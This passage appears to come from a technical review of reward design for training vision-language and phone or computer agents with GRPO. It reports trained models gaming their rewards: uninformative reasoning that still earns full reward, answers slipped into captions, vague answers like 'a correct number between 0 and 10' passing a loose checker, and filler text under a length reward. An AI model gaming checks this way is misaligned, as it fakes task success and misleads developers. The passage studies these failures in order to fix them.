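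Valid alternatives are far more common in multi-step tasks than in single clicks. For *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had people label every valid action in 508 phone tasks and found an average of 2.95 per step. Scoring agents against one recorded path underestimated them by up to 16 points. To book a flight, for example, a user might tap the search button, type a destination or open a shortcut to suggested trips. These actions have different immediate outcomes, so an outcome check tied to one annotated target would also reject the other two.

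Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability $J$ that the agent completes a task of $H$ steps:

$$J \geq 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

Here $M$ is the rate at which the agent matches the recorded action, and $\eta$ is the rate at which it takes another valid action. $C$ measures how far the screens the agent reaches differ from those in the training data, and is 1 if they don't differ. Consider a ten-step task with $C = 1$. An agent that matches the record 70% of the time and takes another valid action 28% of the time makes a mistake on 2% of steps, so it succeeds at least 80% of the time. A second agent gets a higher matching reward because it matches 75% of the time, but it takes another valid action only 15% of the time. It makes a mistake on 10% of steps, so its guaranteed success rate is 0.

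Their remedy has two parts. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its supervised starting point, which limits both the drift to unfamiliar screens and the shift from recorded actions to other valid ones. The second part multiplies every negative advantage by

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa \hat{p},\; 1)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the group that matched the recorded action. With $\lambda_0$ and $\kappa$ both at 0.5, the values Yuan and colleagues chose, the group with two matches in eight has a $\lambda$ of 0.625, and the advantage of −0.58 shrinks to −0.36. The reasoning is that if the model rarely matches the record, its other actions may well be valid. But it may also rarely match because the screen is hard and it is usually wrong, and the formula treats both situations alike.

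On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks in live apps, a small KL penalty raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 21.7% to 25.2%, while a penalty 50 times larger lowered it to 20.0%. Scaling the negative advantages raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 39.1% to 42.6%, though Yang and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to its settings. These results are stronger evidence that the two changes can help than that rejecting correct actions was holding the models back. A KL penalty can help for other reasons, and these comparisons include no run that gave credit for the alternative actions.

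*LiteGUI* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ran that comparison with a 2-billion-parameter model, rewarding it either for matching one valid action or for matching any action on a human-verified list. ScreenSpot-Pro tests single clicks, while OSWorld and Lite-Bench test longer computer tasks. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Training | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld | Lite-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
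| Before reinforcement learning | 42.50 | 11.56 | 55.88 |
| Reward for one valid action | 42.37 | 6.56 | 52.94 |
| Reward for any listed action | 42.69 | 11.84 | 60.58 |

The single-click scores hardly changed, as Yuan and colleagues also found. On OSWorld, the narrower reward cut the success rate almost in half, and the broader one did little more than prevent that loss. One plausible reason is that an agent in a long task often leaves the recorded path and then needs the alternatives that the narrower reward discouraged. But Wu and colleagues used no KL penalty, and adding one, as in *GUI-Libra*, might have prevented some of the loss without extra labels.

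## Answer and format checks that accept empty reasoning

The exact-match and format rewards don't depend on what the model writes between the reasoning tags. *Vision-SR1* attributes two common faults to this: descriptions that don't match the image, and answers that rely on language patterns instead of the image. It proposes a self-rewarding method as a remedy.

### Short reasoning after ordinary GRPO

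Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 272,600 questions from 11 datasets, covering charts, tables, documents, geometry and everyday photographs. The questions came with answers but no worked reasoning. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and each response received an accuracy reward and a format reward.

The model learned to write short, uninformative reasoning, which was enough for easy training questions. It did the same on harder test questions, where such reasoning often wasn't enough. One example shows a stem-and-leaf plot of shipments and asks how many had exactly 56 boxes. The model wrote only that it needed to look for the number 56 in the plot, and answered 1. The correct answer is 0, but this response would have earned full reward if the correct answer had been 1.

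The table compares this model with one given supervised fine-tuning on the same answers, and with Visionary-R1, the repaired version. MathVista and MathVision test mathematics with images, while MMStar and MMBench test visual understanding more broadly.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.6 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 80.7 |
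| GRPO, answer and format rewards | 61.8 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| Visionary-R1 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 |

Ordinary GRPO raised three scores slightly and lowered the fourth by 3.5 points. (The paper's text gives the drop as 1.5, but its table shows 3.5.) Xia and colleagues' conclusion that GRPO does not work directly on vision-language models is too strong. Chen and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on about 25,000 examples, without captions, and it scored 24.4 on MathVision, almost as high as Visionary-R1, but only 61.0 on MathVista. The two teams used different data and different answer rewards, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the repair contributed, but GRPO can evidently help without it.

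Xia and colleagues also say that the model often ignored the image and answered from patterns in the question. They report no test with the images removed or changed, so this claim has weaker evidence than their claim about short reasoning.

Neither reward favours short reasoning directly, since long and short correct responses earn the same. But the usual form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length in tokens. If two correct responses both have an advantage of +1, each token in a 20-token response gets ten times as strong a push as each token in a 200-token one. Among wrong responses, the division weakens the push against the long ones. Zhou and colleagues examined this effect in *GUI-G1*. When they trained on screenshots, correct responses became shorter and wrong ones longer. Dividing by a constant instead raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 82.3% to 83.2%.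 Xia and colleagues' printed objective doesn't divide by length, so the cause of their model's short reasoning is less certain.

### A caption before the reasoning

To make the model look at the image first, Xia and colleagues required it to write a detailed caption, then its reasoning, then the answer, each in its own tags. They also added a reward for informative captions. A language model receives the caption and the question, without the image, and tries to answer. The caption earns 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The full reward is

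$$R = R_{\text{match}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.1 \times R_{\text{caption}}$$

Even with a weight of 0.1, the caption reward can determine the whole update on easy questions. Suppose all eight responses have the right answer and the right format, and four of them have an informative caption. The rewards are 2.1 and 2.0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1 and −1, just as it magnifies a small format weight. Without the caption reward, all eight would tie and the model would learn nothing from the question. When only some of the answers are right, accuracy dominates. In a group of four with one response for each combination of right or wrong answer and good or poor caption, the correct answer with a poor caption gets +0.90 and the wrong answer with a good caption gets −0.90.

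Xia and colleagues tested the parts of the repair in smaller experiments. They trained on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, for the two mathematics benchmarks, and on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, for the other two. The untrained model's scores are the same as in the previous table.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
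| GRPO with a required caption | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| GRPO with a required and rewarded caption | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

More than half of the improvement over plain GRPO came from requiring a caption. Rewarding the caption's content added about 2 points on each benchmark. On the stem-and-leaf question, the model that was only required to write a caption described how such a plot works and correctly answered 0. The model that was also rewarded for the caption's content listed all eleven values as well before it answered. Xia and colleagues give no score for the untrained model when it writes a caption first, so some of the benefit may not need training.

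Plain GRPO gained half a point on MMBench here but lost 3.5 points in the full run, so the loss depended partly on the training data.

The last part of the repair is a KL penalty that weakens during training:

$$\beta_t = \frac{0.04}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. The weight starts at 0.04, falls to 0.02 halfway through and ends at 0. Xia and colleagues compared this schedule with three others, again training on ChartQA and using the caption reward each time.

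| KL weight | MathVista | MathVision | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.04 | 60.9 | 19.3 | Long, meaningless text, then collapse |
| Fixed at 0.008 | 60.7 | 18.7 | Short reasoning in the caption, none in the reasoning section |
| Falling in a straight line | 63.4 | 22.4 | Neither problem |
| Falling along the cosine curve | 64.6 | 22.7 | Neither problem |

With the penalty weight fixed at the common value of 0.04, the repaired model scored lower on MathVista than it had before training. The schedule was therefore as important as the captions, although it added only 0.6 and 0.2 points to plain GRPO. Xia and colleagues explain that a strong penalty steadies early training and a weaker one later allows longer responses. That doesn't explain the drop, which happened in the run that kept the strong penalty throughout. They report only one score per setting, and a repeat run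 might give different scores.

### Whether the caption can contain the answer

In the run with a fixed weight of 0.008, the model left its reasoning section empty and reasoned in the caption instead. This suggests a way to game the caption reward. For example, if the caption states that no shipment had 56 boxes, a language model can answer the question without any description of the plot, and the caption reward only measures what the accuracy reward already measures.

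Xia and colleagues anticipated the problem and prompted the language model to check the caption for answers, explanations and words such as "because" or "therefore", and to reply "Hacking Sample" if it found any. That reply never matches the stored answer, so the caption earns 0. They don't report how often this filter caught a caption, how often it was right, or how the model behaved without it. The language model that applies the filter is part of the 3-billion-parameter model being trained, so the model screens its own captions. They also don't say whether the filter was active in the run where the reasoning moved into the caption, but if it was, it didn't prevent the move.

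No filter of this kind can separate description from answer when the question asks for something printed in the image. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the predicted increase in online sales by 2018, and the stored answer is 23.2. The caption says that online sales increased to 23.2% in 2018. This is a fair description of the bar chart, and it also gives the answer away. The reasoning section then merely repeats that the share rose from 17.5% to 23.2%. (The increase is in fact 5.7 percentage points, so the stored answer rewards a misreading of the question.)

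In such cases an informative caption has to contain the answer, so finding the answer there isn't evidence of gaming. But the captioning model sees the question before it writes the caption, so it could describe only the value the question asks for and still earn the reward. A stricter check would ask the language model a second question about the same image that the captioning model had not seen. Guessing is a smaller problem. About 42% of the training questions are multiple choice, so a useless caption will sometimes earn the reward by luck, but a good one should still earn it more often.

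### Paying for longer reasoning

A simpler remedy for short reasoning is to reward length. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* after running into the same problem. They had trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, with GRPO on questions about spatial relationships, depth and counting, and its reasoning shrank to a generic plan. Asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, and answered "box".

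They then added a reward of 0.001 for every token, so in a group whose responses are otherwise equal, the longest always gets the largest advantage. The responses grew much longer, while accuracy stayed about the same. When asked where a giraffe was relative to a person, the model wrote that the giraffe was not above the person, not below the person, and so on until it reached the token limit. A response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer loses the accuracy and format rewards, so this one probably didn't gain from its length. Training more likely pushed response lengths towards the limit, and some overshot it.

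Zhou, Li and colleagues got more elaborate reasoning from the version of Qwen2-VL-2B without instruction tuning. During training, its responses grew longer, it sometimes reconsidered a judgement midway, and its accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of spatial relationships and counting, rose from 31.4% to 59.5%. They present this as the emergence of real reasoning. However, part of the gain must have come from learning to answer in a usable form, because the model at first wrote web-page code instead of answers and got 0.16% of the depth questions right, far below what guessing would give.

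The instruction-tuned model did better. Its score rose from 55.6% to 63.6% with ordinary training, to 65.4% when the team trained only the image encoder, and to 68.3% when they trained only the language model. All three versions wrote trivial reasoning that was short and generic. Zhou, Li and colleagues also report better results when they asked for the answer alone. They describe their report as work in progress, and they give an example of the trivial reasoning but did not measure how common it was.

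### When short reasoning is enough

Judging which of two objects is nearer, or finding a button, may not require any written steps. Zhou and colleagues tested InfiGUI-R1-3B, a model that reasons before it gives a location, on ScreenSpot. Its accuracy fell as its reasoning got longer, especially when the target was text. They suggest that locating an element on a screen is closer to recognition than to deliberate thought, and they trained their model, GUI-G1, to answer directly. GUI-G1 scored 90.3%, compared with 87.5% for InfiGUI-R1-3B, and used about half as many training examples.

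This evidence doesn't establish that the extra text caused the mistakes. A model may write more when a screen is confusing, so its longer responses would contain more mistakes even if their length had no effect. GUI-G1 also used a different reward and gave small targets more weight.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* provides a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model with and without written reasoning. The developers trained GLM-4.5V to leave its reasoning section empty on request.

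| Benchmark | What it tests | Empty reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | Mathematics with images | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| ChartQAPro | Charts | 54.2 | 64.0 |
| MMMU | University-level questions | 68.4 | 75.4 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| RefCOCO | Finding a described object | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Ref-L4 | Finding a described object | 89.5 | 89.5 |

Written reasoning added 7 to 13 points on the first three benchmarks and nothing on the rest. Its benefit may be larger than the table shows, because answers in the first mode can still contain some explanation.

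Long reasoning can also be poor. Chen and colleagues compared a model trained only with GRPO to models first fine-tuned on worked solutions. The GRPO-only model wrote the shortest responses, earned the highest reward and did best on the benchmarks. The model fine-tuned on 10,000 solutions wrote the longest responses, and its average reward ended at about 0.35, compared with 0.5 for the GRPO-only model. Phrases such as "wait" and "double-check" did not become more common as scores improved.

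Rewards that ignore the content of the reasoning can still produce long reasoning. The single-task models that Sarch and colleagues trained for Vero wrote little on recognition questions but much more on charts and spatial puzzles, so they apparently learned to write more where it helped.

Short reasoning alone is therefore not evidence of gaming. It is a fault when the model fails questions it could have answered by working through them, as with the stem-and-leaf plot. Visionary-R1's higher scores suggest that this happened often on mathematics and charts, although Xia and colleagues changed the captions, the reward and the KL penalty as well as the length. Filler is also a problem for users who read the reasoning to learn how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is right.

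### Vague answers that pass a loose checker

A loose answer checker can reward empty answers as well as empty reasoning. The GLM model that learned to answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" also answered a relativity question about speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Both replies are consistent with the correct value but don't state it. According to *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, they appeared only after more than 500 training steps, so a short trial of the checker could have missed them.

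The run that damaged performance in science and mathematics had weak checkers for both multi-image questions and a group of single-image questions. On the single-image questions, the model changed its outputs in ways that raised the reward without making the answers more accurate. The developers attribute the wider damage to the multi-image checker and conclude that one weak checker can ruin training for every skill. Because both checkers were weak in the same run, the experiment can't confirm which was responsible.

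Their remedy was a separate checker for each kind of task, along with unit tests, small programs that run the checker on typical outputs and compare its verdicts with the right ones. For numbers read from charts, the checker allows a small relative error, except when the number is a year. For text in images, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(n, n^*)}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer into the stored one, and $n$ and $n^*$ are the lengths of the two answers. If the model reads "receipt" as "reciept", $d$ is 2 and the reward is 1 − 2/7 = 0.71.

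The GLM developers also assign a low reward when the reasoning or the answer contains large blocks of repeated text or extensively mixes Chinese and English. Such a check could catch the repeated statements about the giraffe, but it would miss a short, fluent plan to measure the distance to a box and a desk.

### Format as a precondition

Most of these models earn a bonus for correct layout, even when the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues, who gave 0 whenever the program couldn't extract an answer, made format a precondition instead. For answers that are either right or wrong, this amounts to multiplying the two rewards:

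$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{match}}$$

The table shows the advantages in a GRPO group with one response of each kind. The values for the two bonus schemes hold if the program can still find a correct answer in a badly formatted response.

| Response | Bonus, equal weights | Bonus, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | +1.41 | +1.10 | +1.73 |
| Correct, bad format | 0 | +0.88 | −0.58 |
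| Wrong, good format | 0 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, bad format | −1.41 | −1.10 | −0.58 |

The precondition ensures that a wrong answer never gets any reward for its format, even in a group with no right answers. But the update also discourages a correct answer in the wrong format as strongly as a wrong answer. This matters most early in training, when the model still makes many formatting mistakes. Chen and colleagues' models learned the format anyway. The researchers suggest that fewer constraints may also help the model explore, but they didn't train a version with a format bonus for comparison.

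Like the bonus, the precondition does nothing about empty reasoning.

The GLM developers recommend teaching the layout through supervised fine-tuning first to avoid the early formatting mistakes. They warn that when such mistakes are frequent, mixing format and correctness rewards can make training unstable. Chen and colleagues advise against fine-tuning first. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct on 25,000 worked solutions before GRPO, its average score on six mathematics and logic benchmarks was 19.8, compared with 32.5 for GRPO alone. The content of the examples may explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues took their solutions from a text-only model given captions instead of the images. The GLM developers found that examples with a lot of meaningless reasoning made later reinforcement learning severely unstable and sometimes made it collapse.

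## Geometry training with the images removed

Xia and colleagues said that their model often answered from patterns in the question. Researchers can check such a claim with blind training, in which they run reinforcement learning with the training images removed or replaced by a uniform canvas, then test the model with real images. Any improvement must have come from something other than the training images.

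In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried removing the images from Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps of GRPO on 1,288 problems, rewarding correct answers but not format. The vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can use, stayed frozen. Each problem came with its diagram, a caption instead, no image, or a grey canvas. The untrained model had written the captions without seeing the questions.

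Before training, the model's accuracy on the 601 test problems was 0.175. The table shows the gains over that score from three runs per condition, all tested with the real diagrams.

| Shown during training | Average gain | Range over three runs | Share of the real-diagram gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 0.238 | 0.223–0.248 | 1 |
| Caption | 0.171 | 0.156–0.186 | 0.72 |
| No image | 0.137 | 0.128–0.150 | 0.57 |
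| Grey canvas | 0.125 | 0.106–0.136 | 0.52 |

Training without any diagrams produced more than half of the improvement. The diagrams also helped, since even the worst run with them beat the best run without them by a wide margin.

The blind-trained models still needed the diagrams at test time, and without them no condition gained more than 0.05. So a model can get better at solving problems from diagrams without practising on any. For example, it may get better at setting up and solving an equation once it has read the lengths and angles.

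Training without images can work only if the model sometimes earns the reward without seeing the diagram. The untrained model got 6.8% of the test problems right with no image. If the training problems are similar, at most about 30% of groups of five responses contain a correct answer (1 − 0.932⁵). GRPO makes those correct answers more likely.

The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B depended even less on the training images. Training with real diagrams raised its correct answers from 141 to 290, and training with grey canvases raised them to 257, so the grey canvases recovered 116/149 = 0.78 of the gain (95% interval 0.64 to 0.92). Ye and colleagues ran each condition only once at this size.

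### More than learning the answer format

Training on any prompt, with or without a diagram, can teach a model to state its answer clearly, and this alone raises its score. The scoring program found no answer in the untrained 3B model's responses to 104 of the 601 problems.

Ye and colleagues therefore analysed the other 497 questions separately, where the untrained model had already given a readable answer. Training with real diagrams raised accuracy on these by 0.200, compared with 0.107 for no image and 0.101 for grey canvases. The no-image and grey-canvas runs recovered 54% and 51% of the gain from real diagrams, almost the same shares as on the full test.

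Format still mattered. The 104 problems without a readable answer make up 17% of the test but account for about a third of the gain, both with diagrams and without them. Ye and colleagues call this breakdown descriptive because it doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from format.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, found the same effect with black images. They trained on mathematics and physics questions that another model had judged impossible to answer without the image. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B had reached 90% of the format reward, its score on MMK12, a school mathematics test, rose by a further 21.2 points with real images and 19.1 with black ones. On MathVerse, another mathematics benchmark, its score rose by 9.6 points with real images and 3.9 with black ones.

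They also deleted parts of the training text. Blind training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's MathVerse score by up to 26.6 points with a quarter of the text removed, but by close to zero with all of it removed. The model could still have learned a format from empty questions, so most of the blind gain must have come from the text. In mathematics, some of the gain came from the answer options. In physics, the gains usually remained when only one kind of text, such as numbers or formulas, was removed, so the useful cues were spread across several kinds.

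Xiang and colleagues' physics test presents each problem in several versions, from plain text to a single image containing the whole problem. After training with real images, Qwen3-VL-4B improved from 9.9% to 18.3% on the text version and from 6.4% to 10.8% on the image version. When trained with black images instead, it did better, reaching 20.9% and 13.0%.

The gap between accuracy on the text and image versions grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 after training with real images and 7.9 after training with black images. Much of that growth comes from the higher scores. Accuracy on the image version was 65% of accuracy on the text version before training, 59% after training with real images and 62% after training with black images. Training with real images didn't narrow the gap by either measure.

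### Reasoning learned from text

Gains without training images can be legitimate. Mistral trained its Magistral models by reinforcement learning on text alone, starting from models that could already process images. *Magistral* (2025) reports a 12% improvement on the visual version of MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions, with the largest gains on scientific questions that require textual reasoning. In *X-Reasoner* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on text scored higher on MathVista and two other benchmarks than models of its size that had trained on images.

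These models learned to reason, which helps once a model has read the image, but the higher score isn't evidence of better perception. In *VOLD* (2025), text-only training raised the score on the reasoning part of MMStar from 53.5 to 55.9 but lowered the score on the perception part from 58.4 to 54.4. A model that had trained on images showed the same pattern, so the missing images probably weren't the cause.

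*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) uses this division deliberately for models that process sound and video. Most of the improvement in reasoning comes from text-only training, and a smaller amount of audio-visual reinforcement learning then restores perception.

### Paired scenes

To find out which visual skills had changed, Ye and colleagues built a test from pairs of images. Each pair shares one question, such as the coordinate of a named point in a plot, and differs in one fact, so that the two correct answers differ. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly:

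$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\, C_{j,b}$$

Here $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ are 1 if the model answers the first and second image of pair $j$ correctly, and 0 otherwise.

A model that ignores the image scores zero if it always gives its most likely answer, as the proof assumes. It receives the same question twice, so it gives the same answer twice. That answer can match at most one of the two correct answers, so at least one $C$ is 0 and the product is 0. A model that instead picked at random from 14 coordinates would solve about one pair in 196.

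The table shows the pair accuracy of the 3B model before the geometry training, and how much it changed.

| Task | Untrained | Real diagrams | No image | Grey canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the value at a marked location | 0.320 | +0.143 | +0.108 | +0.138 |
| Find a named point and read its coordinate | 0.455 | +0.018 | −0.013 | −0.028 |

Geometry training made the model better at reading a value whose location was marked, and training with grey canvases instead of diagrams helped almost as much. No model can solve these pairs without the images, so training without diagrams must have improved the model's use of images at test time. It did not improve grounding, the task of finding the named point. Even after training with real diagrams, the change in grounding was statistically equivalent to zero within the margin of 0.05 that Ye and colleagues had set in advance.

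### Losing grounding over 400 steps

Ye and colleagues then trained the 3B model for 400 steps with real diagrams throughout. The vision encoder was trainable this time, and the reward gave equal weight to correctness and format. They ran the experiment twice.

| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Grounding pairs, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Grounding pairs, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.175 | 0.455 |
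| 100 | 0.431 | 0.477 | 0.428 | 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.447 |
| 300 | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.449 | 0.400 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.413 |

After training, the model solved about two and a half times as many geometry problems as before, but it was worse at finding a named point in a plot. Ye and colleagues call this "grounding corrosion". Both final losses are statistically significant.

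The geometry score also peaked at step 200 and then fell. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the best geometry score would have chosen step 200, when grounding was less than 0.01 below its starting level, a drop within the margin of error. The clear damage to grounding came later, but step 400 would still have looked like a large success to anyone who checked only the geometry score.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause because it differed from the 100-step runs in training length, encoder, problem selection and reward.

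In the 100-step experiment, each of the three models trained on grey canvases failed 45 to 51 grounding pairs that the untrained model had solved, and most of these pairs were the same across the three models. Within these pairs, all three models got the same 40 individual questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. For 15 of those 39, the answer was the correct number with its sign reversed, most often 1 instead of −1.

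Answers to geometry problems are mostly lengths and angles, which are positive, so training may have taught the models to avoid negative numbers. Ye and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is right, part of the drop in score comes from this habit rather than from getting worse at finding points. At least one model trained on real diagrams made the same mistake on 29 of the 39 questions, so the grey canvases weren't responsible.

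Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, found a similar loss on photographs when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems alone, without a KL penalty. Its MathVerse score rose from 26.3 to 40.7, while its score on LISA, which tests whether a model can outline a described object, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Its MMBench score also rose, from 71.8 to 77.8, so the loss did not extend to every benchmark.

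Their fix mixes other data into the training, including tasks that reward the model for overlap when it locates a described object, and gives more weight to objectives that are still improving or fluctuating. The model then scored 67.2 on LISA and 40.8 on MathVerse. Mixing the data with fixed weights also protected the LISA score, at 65.2, but MathVerse reached only 36.1. The added data directly train the skill that was at risk, locating objects.

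Ordinary training doesn't always harm grounding. In Ye and colleagues' 100-step experiment with the 7B model, training on real diagrams raised grounding accuracy by 0.035, and by 0.038 on a second set of pairs. Training on grey canvases changed it by 0.012 and 0.013, too little to distinguish from zero. At that size, the model learned some grounding from the diagrams, even though most of its gain on geometry problems didn't require them.

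### A task that requires finding the target

Ye and colleagues next built training questions that a model could rarely answer without the image. A program draws labelled points on a coordinate plane and writes a question about one of them without naming it. In one scene with eight points, the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second version of the scene, K8 moves to (6, −1) and everything else stays the same, so K8 is still the lowest point but the answer is 6.

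To answer, the model has to compare the heights of the points, pick out K8 and read its position along the horizontal axis. The question contains no hint about the result. A model that always answers −1 is right about the first version but wrong about the second, and any fixed answer is rarely right across the whole training set. Before training, the 7B model answered such questions 46,080 times without the image and was right 133 times, or 0.3%.

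In other pairs, the two versions differ in which point is lowest, or in something irrelevant to the question. The program also generates a question about the label of the described point, which is K8 in both versions above. The 720 scenes, with two versions each and two questions per version, give 2,880 training prompts. Every training scene has 8 or 12 points.

The reward again gives equal weight to correctness and format. The program grades each response separately, so a model gets no bonus for solving both versions. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with standard GRPO and a frozen vision encoder, and tested it on new scenes with 20 points. Each score is the share of individual questions answered correctly.

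| How the question identifies the point | Untrained | 30 steps | 100 steps | 30 steps with grey canvases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a relation, such as "lowest" | 0.425 | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.385 |
| By name | 0.620 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.680 |
| By name, with an arrow | 0.610 | 0.820 | 0.890 | 0.640 |

The model improved on all three, although it had trained only on the relational questions and the labels. The training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, while accuracy on a separate set of crowded scenes kept rising until step 75. The reward therefore reflected almost none of this learning.

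### Grey canvases and helpful captions

Ye and colleagues used grey canvases to test separately whether the model uses images when answering and whether it learns from them during training. When they replaced the test images, the trained model's accuracy at finding the described point fell to zero. When they instead replaced the training images and tested with real ones, the model did not improve. Over four seeds, the average change after 30 steps was +0.321 with real training images and −0.033 with grey ones. On Geometry3K, replacing the training images had preserved at least half of the gain.

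The blind-trained model had almost nothing to learn from, because few groups were mixed, meaning they contained both right and wrong answers. At the first step, 58 to 67% of the groups for relational questions were mixed when the model saw real images, compared with 2 to 5% when it saw grey canvases. With grey canvases, none of the groups for label questions were mixed. The model did learn the format. In one run, it also changed its default answer to a blank canvas from 0, which is never a correct coordinate in these scenes, to a number that sometimes is. It then scored about 5% on blank versions of the less crowded scenes.

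This control confirms that the task has no worthwhile shortcut that works without the images, but it doesn't test what a model learns when it can earn the full reward another way. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the images and added a detailed caption to each, written by a larger model that hadn't seen the question. From the captions alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of relational questions about 8-point scenes and 44.5% about 12-point scenes.

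The correctness reward reached 0.97 to 0.99 by step 30 whether or not the models trained with captions. But when tested on 20-point images alone, models trained with captions had gained only 0.120, compared with 0.323 for models trained without them, so the captions cut the gain by 63%. Restoring captions at test time raised the caption-trained models' accuracy to between 0.610 and 0.655, still below the 0.730 to 0.760 that the other models reached from the image alone.

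The caption experiment is the paper's strongest evidence that what a model learns from the reward depends on the task as well as the rule. The images, questions, rule and amount of training were the same, but the extra text gave the model an easier way to produce the answer, and answers produced that way were also rewarded. The contrast between geometry problems and coordinate scenes is weaker evidence, because practice on coordinate plots should help with coordinate plots whether or not the questions allow shortcuts.

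### When needing the image is not enough

A task has to require the particular visual skill the developer wants, since a task can require the image and still teach perception poorly. Ye and colleagues report that training on a second set of constructed scenes improved the reading of marked values by 0.15 to 0.23 but did not improve grounding.

The number of steps between reading an image and giving an answer also matters. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained 2-billion-parameter models on pictures of Sudoku grids and of networks to colour. The model first copied the puzzle into text and then solved it, so it had to read the image to succeed. Reinforcement learning still improved the solving more than the reading.

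Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception. For example, if a model copies the grid correctly 40% of the time and solves a quarter of those grids, it earns the reward 10% of the time. In another 30% of responses, it copies the grid correctly but earns no reward, so a third of all failures involve no mistake in perception. The correlation between correct perception and reward is then 0.41, and the training updates often discourage correct perception.

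In Ye and colleagues' scenes, there is little left to do once the model has found the point and read its position. The reward therefore depends almost entirely on perception, which may be why the scenes teach it so well. For longer problems, Wu and colleagues add a separate reward for copying the image correctly:

$$R = \alpha\, a_p + (1-\alpha)\, a$$

Here $a_p$ is 1 if the copy is perfect, $a$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. This reward raised the share of puzzles solved by up to 6.0 points, but it requires a stored transcription of every image, which ordinary photographs don't have. Replacing the transcription with a substitute signal raised the share by 2.2 points.

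*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) finds the same imbalance on existing tests. Across 4 models and 17 benchmarks, reinforcement learning helped more where a larger share of a model's errors came from reasoning rather than perception.

### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

Training only on coordinate scenes has a drawback. Ye and colleagues trained the 7B model for 30 steps on different mixtures of these scenes and ViRL39K, a collection of ordinary visual reasoning questions. The second column gives accuracy at finding a described point among 20, using a different set of scenes from the main test.

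| Share of constructed questions | Described point | Grounding pairs | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.470 | 0.768 | 0.509 |
| None | 0.460 | 0.797 | 0.548 |
| One third | 0.745 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Two thirds | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.522 |
| All | 0.800 | 0.930 | 0.419 |

A one-third share brought more than 80% of the improvement in finding the point and left accuracy on ordinary questions about the same. The constructed scenes alone lowered that accuracy by 0.09. Most of the loss was on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.325. The scenes contain no such questions, so training on them alone may have made the model less likely to choose an option. Each mixture had only one run, so small differences between them mean little.

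The 3B model also learned from the constructed scenes, and its accuracy on grounding pairs rose from 0.455 to 0.585 in 30 steps. Training on geometry problems for 100 steps had barely changed it. But the skill transferred little beyond the training material. The 7B model improved by at most 0.053 at reading marked values in a different style of plot.

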